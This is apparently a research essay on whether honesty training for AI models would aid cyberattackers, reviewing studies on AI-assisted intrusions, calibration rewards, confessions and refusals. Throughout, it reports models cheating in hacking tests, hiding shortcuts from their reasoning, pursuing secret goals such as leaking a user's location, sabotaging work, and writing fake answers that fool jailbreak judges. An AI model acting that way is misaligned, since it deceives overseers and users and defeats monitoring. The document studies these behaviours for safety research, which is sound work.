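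Attackers can also make up for unreliable agents by trying more often. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, a November 2026 analysis by the security consultancy TrustedSec, attributes such agents' success to persistence and the number of attempts they can make. When an agent can easily try thousands of things, one false report of success wastes little effort. A false report of failure may hurt the attacker more, because the attacker moves on from a vulnerable target and nobody goes back to check. Honesty training would presumably reduce both kinds of error, but published investigations are unlikely to show the second kind, because an attack that an agent wrongly abandoned leaves little evidence.

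There is some evidence, however, that agents still lose time without people. *Five AI attacks the same three blind spots*, a comparison by Vectra AI, another security company, includes two cases in which nobody directed the individual steps. These took 4 to 4.5 days, roughly ten times as long as the rest. False results could explain the difference, because an agent that acts on its own mistaken report may spend hours on an approach that a person would have seen wasn't working. But Vectra attributes the difference to how tightly somebody had defined the objective. The comparison covers only five very different cases, one of them a laboratory exercise, so it can't settle the question.

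Slow attacks can succeed too. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an almost autonomous attack in July 2026 in which agents compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. The attack lasted about four days, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. An attacker also doesn't need to be good at checking results to do serious harm. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with the help of agents, despite leaving major gaps in the work.

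### Malware that doesn't work

Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the security company Proofpoint, thinks AI has made many attacks less effective. In a November 2026 talk in Dublin, reported by Coker (2026) in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, she called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". Proofpoint often finds AI-written malware that doesn't run. One criminal group used to send convincing emails in the name of US government bodies. Since it adopted AI, its messages often don't match their subject lines or attachments, and some have no text. In another case, from August 2026, attackers used AI to write an exploit for web browser flaws. The exploit often failed to behave as they intended and made so much noise that defenders could easily spot it.

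Most of this evidence concerns faulty products rather than false reports. If a model warns the user that its program crashes, the product is faulty but the report is true. Honesty training could replace a false claim of success with a warning like that, but it wouldn't make the program run. The user would learn of the problem earlier but would still need the skill to fix it or a model that could.

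Larson doesn't say what the models told the attackers, so the crashes and blank emails neither support nor undermine premise 1. According to Coker, Proofpoint also finds malware whose comments, the notes that explain code to human readers, don't match what the code does. If a model wrote both the code and the comments, it gave a false description of its own work, much like the coding agent with the missing database tables in the first section. Larson gives no figures, but this is some sign from outside Anthropic that false reports still reached attackers in 2026.

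Larson's examples also complicate premise 2. These attackers sent emails with no text, which anyone could have spotted in seconds, so their losses came from not checking. Perhaps they trusted the AI too much, like the film viewers in the previous section who confidently took bad advice. Or perhaps they sent so many messages that a few failures didn't matter to them. A more honest model might help them a good deal in the first case, provided they read its warnings, but it would hardly help in the second.

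The noisy exploit is different because more attempts could not make up for its failures, since each attempt gave defenders another chance to recognise the attack and block it. This is the clearest example in these cases of a failure that attackers could not safely discover by trial. A truthful warning beforehand could have helped them a lot, but the model could have given one only if it knew that the exploit was unreliable, and there is no evidence that it did.

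Larson's account seems hard to reconcile with that of John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, who says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that attackers' operations have benefited from AI. They may be seeing different attackers. Proofpoint presumably sees a great many ordinary attempts, including clumsy ones that fail, while Google's investigators often arrive after a successful break-in and Anthropic picks out its most notable cases. Amazon executives also describe attackers who use AI security-testing software to move fast and blend in, even though the software leaves recognisable traces (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*). AI could plausibly make capable attackers much faster while also producing a lot of broken malware for people who can't tell that it doesn't work.

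### How far false results slow attackers

In 2025, false results were probably more of a nuisance than a barrier to GTG-1002. They gave the operators a reason to stay involved, but the group still attacked about 30 organisations with only short human reviews. By late 2026, false results appear to slow attackers less when the attack consists mainly of breaking in and taking data. Attackers complete such operations in hours, and several test what their agents report. Premise 2 looks weak for these attacks because the attacker soon finds out whether a stolen credential works. It looks stronger for exploits and malware, where the attacker may discover a fault only when the program fails on a victim's machine and exposes the attack.

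The evidence for even this modest conclusion is indirect. Nobody has published the share of false reports in a real operation from 2025 or 2026. There is no case in which the same attacker's results can be compared with and without a more honest model. Some operations in 2026 were faster than GTG-1002, but those attackers had more capable models and often better software around them, so more truthful reports could account for most of the time saved or none of it.

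A better test would compare one model before and after honesty training, as described in the first section. Researchers could have human operators use each version on a simulated network and record how long they took to reach results they could rely on. The operators would have to be free to run their own checks, as real attackers are. Otherwise the test would overstate the time an honest model saves, because it would include delays that real attackers avoid by checking.

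## How honesty is measured and trained

Premise 3 is that honesty training would make models' reports truer in offensive work. This would help an attacker only if the training improved reports about outcomes, the improvement carried over from the ordinary tasks that developers train on, and the attacker saw the reports. Most current methods were designed to catch models that break rules, so much of the evidence concerns honesty about conduct rather than outcomes.

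### Cheating in hacking tests

In its July 2026 study of cheating, AISI asked models about their own offensive work, which few studies have done. In each task, a model had to find a flag (a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system) by exploiting security flaws or working out what a compiled program does. A model cheated if it went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

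Another model then read the full record of each run, including any written reasoning, and marked attempts to cheat. AISI's researchers adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples they had found by hand. It may still miss some attempts, so the researchers treat its counts as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models.

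| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had as many runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too wide to be due to chance, but chance could explain the gaps between neighbouring models in the table. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less often, and AISI thinks much of the difference between models comes from how developers train them.

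The models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the test software for the answer. One task was impossible because of a configuration error. A model working on it set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

As the first section mentioned, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time, but this doesn't quite measure lying. Models that acknowledged an action often described it as allowed, and AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules. A model that believes it followed the rules is being honest when it denies cheating.

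An attacker would also learn very little from the answers about whether a result is real. A model that gets the flag out of the test software and then denies cheating has still produced the right flag, and one that keeps every rule can still hand over a password that doesn't work. AISI knew the flags, so it didn't need to ask the models about outcomes. Its study therefore shows that models' honesty about their conduct is poor in offensive work, but not how often they claim a success they didn't have.

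### Rewards for calibrated confidence

The training method most relevant to attackers changes how developers score answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and gradually shifts towards whatever scores well. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Because a lucky guess scores the same as an answer the model knew, and a confident wrong answer scores the same as admitting ignorance, training encourages the model to guess and sound sure.

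Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with each answer. They then subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual score:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2\,\right]$$

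This is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

For example, if a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being correct, its expected score under the usual method is 0.30, whatever its stated confidence. Under the new reward, its expected score is −0.39 if its stated confidence is 99% and 0.09 if its stated confidence is 30%.

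With the Brier score as the penalty, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated but earns exactly 0, less than the expected 0.09 for an honest guess at 30% confidence. A logarithmic penalty, which is also standard in forecasting, would give that honest guess an expected reward of −0.31, so the model would earn more by giving an answer it knew to be wrong. Damani and colleagues show that penalties with a suitable upper limit, such as the Brier score, avoid this problem.

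The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had no way to know the answer. They trained a second copy with the usual score, then tested both copies on new questions of the same kind and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

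| | Usual score | With Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Same kind of question* | | |
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 50% | 69% |
| *Six other sets* | | |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 50% | 68% |

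Task performance hardly changed, and the stated confidence became much more useful. Ranking matters more to an attacker than calibration error. Unlike Kaddour and colleagues' rescaling of GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates, this training also improved the ranking, from chance to 69%.

That is still a fairly weak signal. Suppose the maintainer with 100 bug reports had labels of this quality and wanted to keep 90% of the real bugs. If the confidence scores of real and false reports follow bell curves of equal width, the maintainer would also have to keep about 72% of the false reports. Each real bug would take about 4.2 hours to find, compared with 5 hours without labels and 1.4 hours with the good labels in the earlier example.

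This training improves the model's reports about outcomes but not its honesty about conduct, because the model states only how likely its answer is to be right. Users see this confidence next to the answer, so an attacker would too. The developer has to know the correct answers to compute the reward, which is easy for quiz questions and harder for long tasks with no automatic test of success. A version of the method for mathematics gave the best calibration when it included a short warm-up phase, but accuracy on other kinds of questions then dropped significantly.

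Some newer models already give useful confidence scores on simple questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. Correct answers had higher confidence than wrong ones about 94% of the time for Sonnet and 96% for DeepSeek. These figures rest on only eight or nine errors per model, and rewording the request for confidence moved 4 to 9% of the scores across an 80% threshold. Kaddour and colleagues' figure for Gemini 3 Pro on programming tasks was 51%. Honesty training therefore has more left to fix on long technical work than on trivia. Attackers want long technical work done, and Damani and colleagues didn't test it.

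Meyer and colleagues also found that when DeepSeek answered the same questions three more times, it repeated four of its nine wrong answers every time. These look like sincere mistakes, which honesty training wouldn't remove.

### Rewards for "I don't know"

A simpler approach gives models credit for declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists prominent tests that mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that declines when unsure. It proposes adding a confidence target to the instructions of tests, including established ones such as SWE-bench, which grades software repairs.

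If the target is $t$, a grader can enforce it by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should decline.

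This proposal concerns how models are graded, so it would change the models themselves only if developers trained them to do well on the revised tests. Users would see the effect in the model's reports of outcomes. Task performance would also change, by design, because the model would answer fewer questions. An agent that followed the rule would present fewer false finds to an attacker, but it would also hold back some real ones that it wasn't sure of. A refusal to answer is also less informative than a stated confidence (in Blackwell's terms, a "garbling" of it), because it shows only that the model's confidence was below the target.

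### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that puts the honest statement in a separate report, rather than in the answer itself as calibration rewards do. The model first answers the user's request as usual. It then receives a system message, an instruction separate from the user's own, to write a confession. In the confession, the model lists every explicit or implied instruction that the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about.

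During training, a separate model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't lower that reward. According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, OpenAI added confessions to about 25% of the training.

The separation matters because the reward for an ordinary answer combines many aims, such as correctness, style and helpfulness, and a false claim of success can raise it. A confession is rewarded only for honesty. OpenAI can train this way without knowing the truth about each answer, but the method assumes that it is easier for a model to give a true account with evidence than to invent a false one that convinces the judge.

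OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking like this and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of runs. This figure may understate how often the model hides its violations, because it also counts runs in which the model had nothing to confess. If a model broke its instructions in 20% of runs, for example, a rate of 4.4% would mean it failed to confess about one violation in five.

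In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count the words properly. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a careless grader, and then admitted in its confession that the lengths were wrong. Confessions can therefore cover both kinds of honesty, since they address whether the outcome met the requirements as well as whether the model broke rules or took shortcuts.

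In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader. As training went on, the model learned to exploit it, so the true accuracy of the answers fell. The confessions improved, even though an equally weak grader scored them, until the model reported nearly every failure. More honest confessions evidently didn't make the answers more honest. This is reassuring for anyone worried about attackers, because attackers would mostly be reading the answers.

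OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, it was almost always confused by ambiguous instructions or unaware of its mistake. Confession training would therefore do little about sincere errors, which may have been much of what misled GTG-1002. The training also may not make models more honest at all. If a model rarely lies in its confessions to begin with, training may simply make it more thorough. A user who reads the confession would benefit either way.

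OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a way to monitor and diagnose models. If only the company reads them, attackers gain nothing from them directly, but they could gain indirectly if the training changed the model's ordinary answers. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Split Personality Training* that confession training adjusts the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that the model uses for its normal work.

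Their own method avoids this by putting an honest reviewer into a small set of extra weights. These weights are off while the model works and turn on only afterwards, when the reviewer examines what the model did. The system then deletes the review from the conversation, so neither the user nor the main model sees it. Because of this design, training the reviewer can't change the model's task performance or its ordinary answers.

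Dietz and colleagues tested the reviewer on a version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in its grading and to deny doing so. One such exploit was mentioning countries' populations where they were irrelevant. Without the reviewer, the model never admitted exploiting a flaw. With it, the model flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a flaw and correctly cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary copy of Llama, which had no information about the invented flaws, flagged 46.1% of the exploiting responses, so the reviewer was probably drawing on information the model had about itself. All of this concerns the model's conduct, and only the developer learns of it.

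### Admitting mistakes and hidden goals

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to make mistakes on purpose and then admit them. They generated 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and turned them into 770 short conversations. The model answers correctly in half of these and incorrectly in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model always replies honestly.

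The researchers then gave the model tasks that looked nothing like a quiz. It had to do an ordinary job for a user while pursuing a second goal that it was strictly told not to reveal. In one task, the model planned a day trip and secretly shared the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it booked flights with only one airline, even though that airline was far more expensive. Afterwards, they questioned the model about its goals.

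The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. The retrained model nearly always admitted it, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs with no secret goal. The F1 score combines the share of secret goals that a model admits with the share of its admissions that are true. The retrained model scored 0.98 out of 1, and the original scored 0. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

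Admitting to a wrong quiz answer is very different from revealing a secret goal, so Li and colleagues investigated what the model had learned from the first that carried over to the second. They repeated the training with very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Most of the effect disappeared when they trained the model to confess to errors that it didn't believe were errors, and most of it returned when the confessions matched the model's mistaken beliefs. The model had apparently learned to state what it believed, whether or not that was correct.

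The retrained model admitted what its instructions had told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Its success rates on the secret goals ranged from 45% to 100%, so it had failures to report, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether it reported them. Their result concerns the model's honesty about its conduct. An attacker who wrote the secret instructions learns nothing from hearing them repeated, though the intended victim would learn a great deal.

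The retrained model did about as well as the original on three difficult tests, as long as the researchers asked it to reason step by step, and it was just as good at pursuing its secret goals. But training it to give false answers reduced how often it followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, from 72% to 61% of the time.

Unlike an internal confession, this kind of honesty is available to anyone who asks, including a malicious user. Attackers could benefit if the training also made models answer truthfully when asked whether a piece of work had succeeded. This effect is plausible because the quiz training is similar to that situation.

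### Google's misapplied penalty

Attempts to discourage misbehaviour can also make models less open. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by not mentioning shortcuts, even if it kept taking them.

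In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to these signs, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

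In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. The run was small, and none of it went into a released model.

Other companies have made similar mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a mistake of this kind affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. At OpenAI, graders could see the reasoning of recent models during parts of their training, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

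Models may stop mentioning cheating in their reasoning even if developers penalise only their final answers. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on simple artificial tasks, reports that models penalised for mentioning in their final answer that they had cheated also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. In honesty training, penalising admissions may therefore suppress them without stopping the behaviour. OpenAI's confessions avoid this by never lowering a reward because of what the model admits.

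These experiments and the published results for Google's finished model both concern conduct. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The honesty section of the safety report also covers cheating and models that exceed their instructions. An attacker couldn't learn from any of this how often the model reports a false result.

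Developers have more reason to want honest self-reports now, because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it did. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, and 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating left no sign in its reasoning, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. They are getting better at solving problems without written reasoning and at controlling what they write in it. Companies that can't read a model's reasoning will have to rely more on what it reports, so they will probably do more honesty training whether or not it helps attackers.

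### Would the honesty carry over to attacks?

Developers are unlikely to train models to report truthfully on real attacks, so attackers would benefit only if honesty learned on other tasks carried over. In several experiments, honesty carried over to quite different tasks. Li and colleagues found that training models to be honest about quiz answers also made them more honest about secret goals. Dietz and colleagues excluded every topic related to exploiting graders from one version of their training, and the reviewer still judged 96% of responses correctly.

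Honesty training doesn't always carry over to other tasks, though. Li and colleagues also trained a copy of GPT-4.1 only to admit wrong answers that were already in the conversation, without training it to produce them. That copy admitted its secret goals far less often on two of the four tasks, and further questions recovered no details on any of the four. One explanation they offer is that training a model to give false answers makes it less truthful, so training it to admit them has more untruthfulness to correct. If so, honesty training may carry over widely only when it covers tasks that the model would otherwise misreport.

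Damani and colleagues' results suggest that a model's ranking of its answers by confidence carries over to unfamiliar kinds of questions better than its exact probabilities do. On such questions, the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21, but the chance that a correct answer ranked above a wrong one fell only from 69% to 68%. An attacker deciding which of an agent's finds to check first needs the ranking more than the exact probabilities.

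Researchers have also tested honesty training on models that developers had trained to hide the truth about some subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* covers 90 questions on politically sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, that Chinese models often answer falsely. The researchers trained two Qwen models on examples of honesty unrelated to these topics. This training was among the methods that most reliably increased truthful answers, though no method removed all the falsehoods. If general honesty training can partly overcome deliberate training to hide the truth, it seems likely to reduce false reports about hacking too, since those are mostly accidental.

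Attackers who disguise their work also make it easier for honesty training to carry over to attacks. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing. A model that accepts this claim has no basis for reporting its results differently than it would to a real tester. Developers want real testers to get truthful reports, and training that achieves this would presumably also help a convincing impostor. A model that detects the deception may refuse or otherwise behave differently.

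How much the attacker gains from honesty training depends on why the reports are false. The training most clearly targets results that the model knows it made up. *Censored LLMs* mentions an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that fabricated a report of search results when it knew that the user couldn't check them. The training would do much less for an agent that finds an old password and wrongly believes it still works.

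Calibration training could also help in the second case, by teaching a model to report uncertainty about whether a password works. But the model would have to recognise its own uncertainty in long technical tasks, which Kaddour and colleagues found that the agents they tested could barely do.

None of these experiments measured offensive uplift. Damani and colleagues scored answers to questions, and the others mostly counted admissions of misbehaviour or falsehoods about politics. Premise 3 therefore rests on extrapolation. It is probably right about the direction of the effect, because honesty carried over to unfamiliar tasks in several experiments and because disguised attacks resemble legitimate work. But carry-over depends on how developers do the training, and the size of the effect is much less certain. Only the calibration reward has clearly improved the reports about outcomes that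 users see. In a small model, it improved ranking enough that someone with many unchecked finds would save perhaps a sixth of their checking time.

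## Honesty, refusals and deliberately wrong answers

Honesty training could also help attackers by making models less willing to refuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses is often withholding something it knows. If honesty training weakened these refusals, malicious users would get more help, whether or not the model's reports became more reliable. Some models also answer harmful requests with plausible falsehoods, and honesty training might remove this unplanned protection.

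### Truthfulness methods that weakened refusals

The most direct evidence of a conflict comes from Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and made it more truthful in three ways. Two were existing methods, ITI and TruthX, which push a model's internal activity towards patterns that go with true answers as it runs. For the third, the researchers trained a small add-on to give wrong answers, found the direction in which the add-on pushed the model's internal activity, and steered the model the opposite way.

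The researchers measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person. They also gave the model harmful requests from two sets, AdvBench and StrongReject, and used another model, LlamaGuard 3, to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. ITI and TruthX both made the model more truthful, but it also gave unsafe answers to harmful requests more often. With their own method, the researchers could also vary how strongly they pushed the model toward truthfulness.

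| Steering | Correct on TruthfulQA | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step towards falsehood | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 step towards truth | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 steps | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 steps | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 steps | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 steps | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Steering by two steps did little harm to safety but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. At five steps, the model still got almost three-quarters of the questions wrong, and it had mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

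Some of this collapse may be due to general damage to the model. Two of the steered model's sample answers open with garbled English, which suggests that the steering disrupted more than truthfulness and refusal. The unsafe answers also weren't necessarily useful to an attacker. One example that Mahmoud and colleagues list as a successful attack, from the model with ITI, explains how to light a campfire in a fire pit and keep it under control.

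Their explanation is that truthfulness and refusal share components. A language model contains many attention heads, parts that carry information from one place in the text to another. The researchers switched off one head at a time and measured how much less likely this made a wrong answer and a right answer to the same question:

$$C = (\text{drop in log-probability of wrong answer}) - (\text{drop in log-probability of right answer})$$

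A positive $C$ means the head was supporting the wrong answer. They repeated the procedure with pairs of refusals and harmful answers, and found that some of the heads that supported false answers also supported refusals. Steering the model towards truth turned down these shared heads. One plausible reading is that the heads help suppress information the model has, which can produce a falsehood in one context and a refusal in another.

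Mahmoud and colleagues tested the explanation by disabling the 20 heads with the most overlap, and unsafe answers became much more common. But they had picked those heads partly because the heads supported refusals, so disabling them should weaken refusals whether or not they also matter for truthfulness. A stronger test would have compared this result with the effect of disabling 20 heads that support only refusals.

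Another of their experiments suggests that refusals can weaken without any gain in truthfulness. They trained the same model further on harmless common-sense questions. Unsafe answers rose from 0.8% to 9.2% on AdvBench and from 0.3% to 9.9% on StrongReject, while the score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA barely changed, from 34.8% to 34.6%. Refusals seem to be fragile enough that many kinds of training can weaken them. Honesty training may be risky for that reason, but no more so than training a model to be better at something else.

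### A remedy, and newer models

Mahmoud and colleagues' remedy protects refusals while the model trains on something else. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into simpler features, picks out features linked to refusals but not to false answers. Each training step would normally change the model's weights by some update $g$. The method subtracts the part of the update that would alter the refusal features:

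$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_{\text{refusal}}(g)$$

Here $\Pi_{\text{refusal}}(g)$ is the part of $g$ that lies in the directions of those features.

With this protection, the same common-sense training left unsafe answers at 0.6% on AdvBench and zero on StrongReject. The model's accuracy on the training task rose from 46% to 83%, slightly more than with a standard form of lightweight training, and its TruthfulQA score rose to 36.5%. The protection also worked fairly well when the researchers made a tenth of the training data harmful, with unsafe answers on AdvBench reaching 4%, compared with 55% after lightweight training without the protection. On another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, protected training left refusals about as strong as before.

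The conflict therefore looks avoidable, at least in small models. But the researchers tested the remedy on common-sense training, not on the steering that had done the most damage. The remedy also requires a trained sparse autoencoder, and they acknowledge that this may make it impractical for large models.

These results are weak evidence about 2026 models. The largest model in the study was Llama-2-Chat 70B, from 2023. With ITI, three sizes of Llama-2-Chat gave unsafe answers to 9% to 26% of AdvBench requests, with no clear trend by size, but the researchers' table has no figures for the same models without ITI. Developers of current models can also test refusals after each round of training and fix any problems they find. Many add separate classifiers that block harmful requests even when the model would comply.

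The study also measured accuracy on general knowledge, not honesty in self-reports. Under its definition of truthfulness, models should withhold as little relevant, harmless information as possible, so some tension with refusals was likely from the start. A model can truthfully report that a repair failed without becoming more willing to write malware. The study gives developers good reason to check refusals after honesty training, but it provides little evidence of how much that training would weaken them.

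### Training models to deceive

In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2026) trained models to mislead users on chosen topics while answering accurately on others. The deceptive models became more likely to produce hate speech and stereotypes. This suggests that honesty and refusal are not simply opposed, because if they were, training a model to deceive should make it safer.

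In the study's first version, *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), the researchers trained GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on just 100 misleading answers to trivia questions. They then gave each model 150 prompts on subjects such as religion and gender, generated ten answers to each, and kept the most toxic. The average toxicity score of these answers rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. None of the training examples were toxic, and Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the models inferred wrong norms from the incorrect facts they were trained on.

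In that version, they compared the retrained models with the originals, not with copies trained on 100 true answers. Some of the rise could therefore have come from the extra training itself, since common-sense training alone weakened refusals in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

The two findings are compatible because the interventions are not opposites. Steering a model towards truth directly changes components that it also uses to refuse. Training it on lies may teach it something broader about what kind of assistant it is supposed to be. This second kind of side effect occurred in Li and colleagues' honesty training, described in the previous section, where the part that taught GPT-4.1 to give false answers also made it less likely to put the developer's instructions above a user's.

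The studies also measured different harms. Toxicity refers to offensive or prejudiced language, while AdvBench and StrongReject test whether a model complies with dangerous requests. A model could therefore become more toxic without becoming more useful to an attacker.

The evidence is mixed on premise 4, that no other effect of honesty cancels what attackers gain from it. Vaugrante and colleagues' result gives some reason to hope that honest models are also safer in other respects, but it shows that lies do damage, not that honesty training strengthens refusals. How developers train for honesty probably matters more than whether they train for it at all.

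### Refusing, sabotaging and making mistakes

A model that doesn't give an attacker working help may have refused, secretly sabotaged the work or made an honest mistake. Honesty training affects these three cases differently.

| Behaviour | Does the model believe its answer is good? | Does the user know that help is missing? | Expected effect of honesty training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | It gives no answer | Yes | None directly |
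| Secret sabotage | No | No | The model stops pretending |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | Little, unless the model learns to state its doubts |

A model can refuse a request and still be completely honest, because it can decline to share what it knows without saying anything false. It doesn't have to give its reasons. Secret sabotage is dishonest by definition, since the model presents an answer as help while believing that it won't work. If an agent sabotages a task this way and reports success, its report is also a lie. A model trained to write confessions would have to mention the sabotage in its confession.

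Sabotage and mistakes can look identical from the outside. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes investigations of agents that act against their operators, in which Anthropic asks whether the model made an ordinary mistake or understood the conflict and pursued its own goal anyway. When a model has helped with something harmful, Anthropic also asks whether it recognised the harm, because failing to recognise harm and helping despite recognising it need different safeguards.

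The false results that Claude gave GTG-1002 were probably mistakes or careless fabrication, not sabotage, because a model that believed the operators' cover story had no reason to mislead them.

If honesty training stops a model from sabotaging harmful work, the effect on attackers depends on what the model does instead. If it refuses openly, attackers are no longer misled by sabotaged work, but they still get no working help. They become more capable if it helps properly. Developers who train for honesty therefore need to make sure the model openly refuses harmful work it would otherwise have sabotaged.

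### Fake answers to harmful requests

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) studied how readily models choose this kind of deception. They told each model that it couldn't be honest, helpful and harmless all at once when answering a harmful request, so it had to give up one. It could give up honesty by writing a fake answer, helpfulness by refusing, or harmlessness by really complying. The instructions included examples of each option, and the model reasoned before choosing.

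Panfilov and colleagues gave this choice to more than 80 models, and many of the most advanced lied when they could have refused. It was hard to predict which models would lie, even within one company's range. Grok-3 almost never lied, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did. The researchers tested whether training methods, reasoning before answering or a general tendency to lie explained the pattern, and found that none of them did. More capable models weren't clearly more likely to lie either. The correlation was 0.21 across 41 models, which could easily be due to chance.

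The experiment's instructions made it impossible for models to be honest, helpful and harmless at once, and offered lying as an option. The results therefore show what models prefer when forced to choose. Models probably lie to attackers less often in ordinary use, but the experiment didn't measure that.

In a separate test, the researchers told models to write fake answers and submitted them to eight automatic judges. Evaluators use such judges to decide whether a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's refusals, has worked. The fake answers fooled all eight, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. LlamaGuard seemed to do best only because it also missed a lot of content that really was harmful.

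The researchers had more success with linear probes, simple classifiers they trained to recognise dishonesty from a model's internal activity. In three models of about 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged over 99% of the fake answers and less than 5% of answers to ordinary requests. They also worked reasonably well on mathematics problems with harmful-sounding themes, where wrong answers are easy to verify.

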